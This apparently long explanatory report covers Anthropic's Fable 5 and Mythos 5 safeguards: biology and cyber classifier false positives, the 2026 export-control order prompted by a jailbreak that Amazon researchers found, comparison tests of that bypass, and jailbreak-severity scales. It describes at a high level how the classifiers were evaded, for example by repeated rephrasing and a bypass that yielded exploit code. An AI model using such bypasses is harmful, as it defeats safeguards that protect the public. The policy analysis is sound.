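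Anthropic's third reason was time. It said a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months, so it launched with a crude one and planned to refine it. Whether this was fair to biologists depends on the comparison. They were no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, but they were much worse off than programmers, who paid the same price for access.

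### Why biology was the hardest case

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough for Fable 5, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and the models had become better at practical scientific work.

One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies into patients' cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, but shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict here, so the result falls far short of showing that the model could design one.

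Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A narrower filter would have had to infer each user's intent, which is hard when honest work, such as growing a pathogen for a live vaccine, can look the same as preparing a weapon. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request for help isolating those toxins could not distinguish a drug developer from a poisoner. Asking users why they want the help would not solve much, because a poisoner can claim to be developing a drug.

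In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block and allow. Staff added detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about their lab results, their symptoms or their biology homework, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

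Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85% reduction thus came from the easier part of the problem. A question about a blood test looks different from a question about making a weapon, so a better classifier can learn to separate them. But drug research is blocked on purpose, so even a classifier that applied Anthropic's rules perfectly would block the captopril team's requests.

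### Few attackers among many users

Even an accurate filter blocks far more honest users than attackers if attackers are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model receives one million requests, ten of them malicious, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones.

- It stops 10 × 0.99, or about ten malicious requests.
- It also stops 999,990 × 0.05, or about 50,000 harmless ones.

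Only about one blocked request in 5,000 is malicious. If the developer cuts false positives by 85%, the filter still blocks 7,500 harmless requests to stop the same ten malicious ones, so about one blocked request in 760 is malicious. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

Even ratios this bad don't show that the filter is a mistake, because wrongly blocking a request may do far less harm than answering a malicious one. Suppose each wrongly blocked request costs its user $50 in lost work. The original filter then costs $2.5 million, or about $250,000 for each malicious request it stops. Suppose also that each malicious request, if answered, would add a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that does $100 billion of damage. Stopping it is worth $100,000, so the original filter costs more than it saves. After the 85% cut,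 the cost falls to about $38,000 per malicious request, and the filter is worthwhile. If a fallback to Opus costs the user only $1 on average, even the original filter saves far more than it costs.

The 99% figure is less reassuring than it looks because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who rephrased a request 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One answer is rarely enough for an attack, but because attackers can keep trying, developers also look for patterns across many requests. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to find such repeated attempts, so honest users also lose some privacy.

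The overall fallback rate, fewer than 5% of sessions, doesn't show which users are most affected. A virologist could encounter a fallback in nearly every session while a web developer encounters almost none.

### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". He said the model had not yet read any files or code, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Stored memory might explain such a case, since the classifiers check that too, but his report doesn't show whether it did. Other users filed similar complaints about harmless messages, and a classifier that Anthropic added after suspending Fable in June flagged even more routine coding requests.

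The reaction was sharper because of how Anthropic had promoted the model. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic presented Fable 5 as far ahead of its rivals in drug discovery. Researchers then learned that it would pass their biology and chemistry questions to an older model.

Another of Fable's safeguards, which applied to requests about developing frontier language models, caused a separate dispute because it intervened without notifying users. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and could be released quickly.

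Without a notice, an attacker may give up or accept a poor answer instead of rephrasing the request. But honest users don't see a notice either. A researcher who knows that Fable's safeguards were triggered can use another model or complain. One who doesn't know may blame the method for a poor result, or publish a comparison of AI models in which a safeguard affected one of them. A hidden false positive can therefore do more harm than a visible one, even if hidden ones are rarer.

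Anthropic reversed the decision within days, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson also admitted that the company's safeguards had been too strict and promised fewer false positives in biology.

The restriction itself remained. Anthropic described it as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable to speed up their own frontier models, and said it covered large-scale data pipelines and software for certain non-standard chips. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. His position has some merit, because a company that restricts help with building competing models also protects its own business. The biology and cyber restrictions drive customers away from Anthropic, so they are easier to accept as safety measures.

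### Checking the user instead of the request

If a developer cannot tell the purpose of a request from its text, it can consider who is sending it. Anthropic does this through trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. That version is now called "Mythos", and what it permits depends on the programme. A biologist in the Life Sciences Verification Program gets safeguards suited to professional research, but the cyber restrictions remain.

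Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security workers in October. These levels cover the Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models, whose public versions also block most cyber work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
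| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must run background checks, use company-controlled devices and supply evidence of their work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities, including extortion and attacks that cause physical damage, remain off limits to everyone.

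OpenAI runs a similar scheme for security workers, called Trusted Access for Cyber.

The rules suit established organisations best. A freelance tester can get Defense Access but cannot use Claude to write exploits, even with a client's written permission. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. People on Claude's free plan cannot apply. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only certain US organisations could use it, which excluded foreign hospitals and universities as well as foreign attackers.

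Vetting also produces false positives. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This gives Anthropic considerable power over people whose jobs depend on the model.

A credential is better evidence of who a user is than of what they intend to do. This is a particular weakness in biology, where some of the users Anthropic has had to stop were scientists. Vetting still helps, because it attaches a name to each request and makes it harder for a banned user to return under another account. It also raises the share of honest users, so a looser filter does less harm. However, approved users still need to be monitored.

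Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's skill without vetting each customer. Business customers outside the cyber programme can use it through Claude Security, which scans their code and suggests patches. Limiting the task seems promising for software, where a tool can find a flaw without giving the customer an exploit. It is harder to see an equivalent for a virologist, whose work varies from one experiment to the next.

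### The cost to science

Anthropic's own results give some idea of what outside biologists have missed. Its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. Two outside organisations tested Mythos 5.1's designs in the laboratory, and nearly half bound to their targets, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* calls typical in the field. Finding a molecule that binds is only the first step towards many common drugs, and most drug candidates fail later.

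The loss to science is the difference between Mythos and the model a biologist can use instead. That difference was large in September, when Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Opus 5, which answered the biology questions blocked on Fable, scored 29%. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public model Opus 5.5 had reached 58.7% on the same benchmark. In protein design, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. Biologists outside the programme get less than this comparison suggests, because the public Opus 5.5 has its safeguards on and Fable's biology requests still go to Opus 5.

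If Opus is nearly as good as Mythos at a task, falling back to Opus barely hinders either an honest scientist or an attacker, which weakens the case both for and against the restriction. If Mythos is far better, the fallback hinders both of them much more. The filter is most useful where Mythos adds much more to weapons work than to medicine, but the captopril example suggests that such tasks may be hard to isolate.

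Anthropic's own scientists do not have to wait for access. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a lab in the San Francisco Bay Area and plans to run early-stage drug programmes in areas other companies find unprofitable. A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, described the company's approach as balancing faster drug development against the risk of wider access. He may well be sincere, but Anthropic does biology research itself while deciding which outside researchers may use its best biology model. That arrangement would be easier to trust if an independent body heard appeals from rejected scientists.

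### Narrower filters in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The cyber filters have improved in a way that the biology filters have not. Since September, Fable 5.1 has allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities, but requests to write exploits still go to Opus. The line is now roughly where defenders' and attackers' work begins to differ. Fable 5.1 also redirects requests to search compiled programs, probably because owners usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5.

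Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, cut blocks by about another 55% overall, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Together, the two cyber reductions would leave about 16% of the original blocks (0.4 × 0.4), although Anthropic measured them on different sets of products. Most biology research is still blocked, and scientists who want Fable's full ability have to apply for Mythos.

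For AI development, Anthropic took a different approach with Fable 5.2. It limited some research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models, so that the model performs about as well at them as Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, this did not affect related skills such as programming. A developer can therefore sometimes limit one skill without losing related ones, although skills in general-purpose models are usually described as harder to separate. A model that lacks a skill needs no classifier to block its use, which avoids false positives. But Fable and Mythos are the same model, so removing dangerous biology skills in training would also take them away from the vetted scientists for whom Anthropic created the separate version.

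## The June 2026 export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on public sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It withdrew the controls 18 days later, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

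### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, a person close to the company told Reuters (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a copy of which Bloomberg obtained (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026).

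In export law, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. That evening, it announced the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

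Two weeks later, Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide the model to a list of approved organisations and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

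| Date | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

### The government's case

Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the administration's chief AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order a day later. He said, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way around the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's full cyber capabilities. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's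 chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order after he declined. Sacks considered a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable to be serious.

Lutnick's letter also based the order on what he saw as an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. The news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which might let the group distil it into a model of its own. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks use of its products from inside China. The worry had some basis, though, because outsiders had got into the restricted Mythos model in April.

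The two reasons are stronger together, because the safeguards were the main thing keeping Mythos's cyber skill from Fable's public users. A narrow bypass can also be extended quickly. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK's AISI, testing Fable 5, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. An official who learns of a narrow bypass cannot know how much it will allow a few days later, and a foreign intelligence service has the staff to extend it quietly. A short suspension while experts investigate is therefore defensible, even if the bypass later turns out to be trivial.

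That defence weakens over time, because the harm to users grows while testing should reduce the uncertainty, yet the order had no end date. The order also suited the danger poorly, because it restricted access by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone. An American criminal who knew the bypass could lawfully have kept his account, and would have lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

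### Anthropic's comparison tests

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the bypass as narrow. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It repeated its warning from the launch that no developer could yet rule out every jailbreak. It argued that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

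By 30 June the company had better evidence. Anthropic had checked the Amazon findings against weaker models:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities.
- In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

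If these results are right, everything the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 was available elsewhere. The Kimi result is directly relevant to Lutnick's stated fear, because Chinese intelligence would have little need for an American model to do work that a Chinese model can do.

The tests don't show whether the same bypass would have worked on a hard target that only Mythos 5 can crack, because they used flaws that are easy for any competent model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no Mythos-level skill, but its announcement doesn't describe testing it on such a target.

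The company's account also changed slightly. Its first statement did not mention the exploit code, and its second placed the whole episode within Fable's "safety margin" of probably harmless requests. Yet Anthropic soon published a list of high-risk uses that includes developing exploits. Demonstrating that a flaw is real falls far short of building a working weapon, and defenders need such demonstrations too, but the safeguards had let through something close to what Anthropic built them to stop.

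Many security professionals took the company's side. More than 80 executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

### The model or the product

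Officials judged the underlying model by what an attacker could do with it if the safeguards failed, while Anthropic judged the product by what this bypass would let a Fable user do that a GPT-5.5 user could not.

The chance that a bypass opens up the model's full skill connects the two views. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model without safeguards would add $2 billion of expected harm a year. If attackers have a 1% chance of getting its full skill, the safeguarded product adds about $20 million. If the chance is 50%, it adds $1 billion. Anthropic's comparison tests show that this bypass had not opened up the full skill, but they don't measure how likely the next one is to do so, and neither side published an estimate.

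The treatment of Mythos 5 complicates the government's position. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is no evidence about Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and didn't need a jailbreak. Restricting Mythos 5 makes sense only if the danger lies in the model's cyber skills and who might get access to them. But Lutnick then let Mythos 5 return first, to organisations he had approved, and kept Fable 5, which has the safeguards, off the market for four more days. Officials were apparently more willing by then to give known users the full capability than to rely on doubtful safeguards with unknown users. Anthropic's own division between Mythos and Fable follows much the same logic.

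### Whether using a model exports it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the military-intelligence rule in the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

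BIS can impose such a requirement by writing privately to one company in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The Anthropic letter covered all foreigners worldwide, which is an odd use of a rule written for a short list of countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for it.

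The more basic problem is whether a person who uses a model remotely receives an export at all. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export, and so is a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends prompts and receives answers, while the model's weights and code stay on the company's servers. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

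The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model through distillation, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument. BIS decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. The regulations also exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, from the rule on releases inside the United States, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison with object code is good, though distillation may have become more practical than reconstructing source code.

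Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. This theory would match the government's worry more closely. However, Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help make or use. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework "facially plausible". The Harvard essay, written afterwards, described the order's legal backing as "novel and uncertain".

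Earlier controls, such as the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, dealt with model weights, which suit export law much better. Whoever copies the weights has the whole model and can run it without the developer, so there is an identifiable item and a moment when it changes hands. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* contrasts such transfers with a service that anyone can call from anywhere at any time. A rule on weights would not have affected ordinary Fable users, but it could have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, including, as Rozenshtein notes, people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

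In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, saying it stifled innovation. In June 2026 it imposed a much broader export-control order on Anthropic, covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but it has not become law. BIS acted without it in November, issuing a rule that restricts Chinese companies, among others, from renting computing power on advanced chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant departure from the bureau's earlier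 advice that supplying computing capacity fell outside the regulations. The rule covers chips and servers, so the legal status of remote access to a model is as unclear as it was in June.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

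Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Mondaq also reports that the company changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this data, it could comply with a similar order in future by cutting off only foreign nationals. American customers would keep their access, which would also make such an order politically easier to issue.

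### Arbitrary or political

Anthropic and the administration were already in a bitter dispute. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and that the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order.

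Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. He called it "cartoonish" that a government that favours selling advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company. He wrote that when a developer's publicity keeps presenting its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

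The evidence of a political motive is suggestive at best. Hegseth's pleasure is little evidence of why Lutnick acted. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so its concern extended beyond one company.

The charge of arbitrariness is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, according to CNAS, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it in six hours in April. That was a worse failure than any known for Fable 5. Officials could answer that jailbreaking GPT-5.5 unlocked less capability, but they never published how capable a model or how severe a jailbreak had to be before they would act. In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four companies' safeguards. The testers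 broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those on GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, which by then had an extra classifier.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that a phone call had not prompted it (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told a sceptical Republican that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

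Some critics accept that the government needs a way to intervene. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that it should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment and with protection against favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that officials had no proportionate remedy. CNAS suggests several, including repairing the safeguards and limiting access to users who have proved their identity. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other countries' products, even inferior ones. Customers in Canada or Britain who lost Fable 5 for 18 days have a reason to switch, whether or not the order improved security.

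### What Anthropic agreed to

In a letter of 30 June, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and report malicious activity. The commitment to work with the government also covers future models, so the government gained a say in releases that the original order did not cover.

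Anthropic described its commitments in more detail, saying it would give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained an extra classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier annoyed many honest programmers, although by Anthropic's own account the technique had given attackers nothing new.

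CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for Lutnick, because CAISI is part of his department. It would also mean that the case for an emergency order depended almost entirely on the capabilities the original safeguards restricted.

### Grading a jailbreak

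Much of the dispute was over whether the bypass was serious, and there was no agreed scale for judging this. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, that scores jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
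| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or remains secret | Anyone can find it online |

The sum of the scores sets a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if the sum understates the danger, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in very widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

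The Amazon finding would probably score zero under that rule, given the comparison tests. That result would be convenient for Anthropic, since the scale is its own, but the rule is still sensible because it applies the test of marginal uplift to safeguards.

The weakness is that the baseline changes over time. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. That is reasonable for a single flaw that most organisations have had years to patch, but more troubling for a general skill. If one developer sells a highly capable model with poor safeguards, attackers can use that model, so jailbreaks of other developers' models score lower even though the world has become more dangerous.

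CNAS had proposed a different scale on 26 June. It uses similar criteria but also considers whether a jailbreak still works during long autonomous tasks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would apply the scale, reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on other companies' models. Under this process, the government would have run the comparison tests itself, ideally before it acted.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a successor to Anthropic's draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the two strikingly similar. The new version scores four criteria, nearly identical to the draft's, from 0 to 3 and groups them into severity and likelihood. As in the draft, capability gain limits the final rating, and the baseline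 moves as models improve. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero can still be harmful and that developers should still handle it through their ordinary security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

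## Government review before release: the classified US threshold and its critics

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration took the harsher step of ordering Anthropic to block foreign users. The 2023 executive order used a published amount of training computation to decide which developers had to report. The new threshold is a classified level of cyber skill, so the public cannot know which models exceed it.

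### How the review is meant to work

The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way of testing AI models' cyber skills.
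2. They settle the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting CISA, White House advisers and others.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
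5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

The 30 days come before the model's release to partners, not its public release, and the order sets no limit on how long partners may have exclusive access. Its last provision on the subject says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

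The order covers only cyber skill, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws and the distribution of patches. That could help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Project Glasswing exposed, but the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

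Government testing of AI models began before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examine their models since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI is a civilian body, whereas the order gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and made the test secret.

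*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump called off signing that draft in May, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some of those involved wanted participation to be mandatory. David Sacks, who later defended the export-control order, secured the voluntary framework and the shorter period. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for the language against licensing.

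The length of the review matters because honest users lose the model's benefits during a delay, even if the review finds nothing. In the invented example used earlier, a model brings honest users $5 billion a year and adds $2 billion a year of expected harm, so keeping it off the market causes a net loss of $3 billion a year. Suppose a review might reveal a weakness, and fixing it would prevent $1.8 billion of harm over the following year at no cost to honest users. The table shows how likely the review must be to find that weakness for the delay to break even.

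| Delay | Net loss from waiting | Chance of a discovery needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | $0.12 billion | 6% |
| 30 days | $0.25 billion | 14% |
| 90 days | $0.74 billion | 41% |

A government review delays release less if officials work while the company is still running its own tests, since the model would not have been on sale then anyway. The review is also more useful if trusted partners use the time to repair their systems. Still, a three-month review needs a much better reason than a one-month review, and Sacks reasonably asked for the shorter one.

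### GPT-5.6, released in stages

The government tried this approach before it had finished designing it. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access one customer at a time, and that the first group had 20 partners.

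OpenAI started the limited release on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company said it had agreed to this step because it seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)), 13 days after the limited release began.

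One test of writing exploits gave some reason for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level of cyber skill in its policy.

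Officials had no finished threshold of their own to apply, because the agencies had until 1 August to set one. The public cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 would have counted as a covered model, or what result would have delayed its release for longer. The 13-day delay was mild and much less disruptive than the shutdown of Fable 5, but it is a weak precedent for a rule because nobody outside the process knows what the model had to pass.

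### What leaked from the August framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the administration had finished the framework on time. The next day, staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies that were not invited did not see it.

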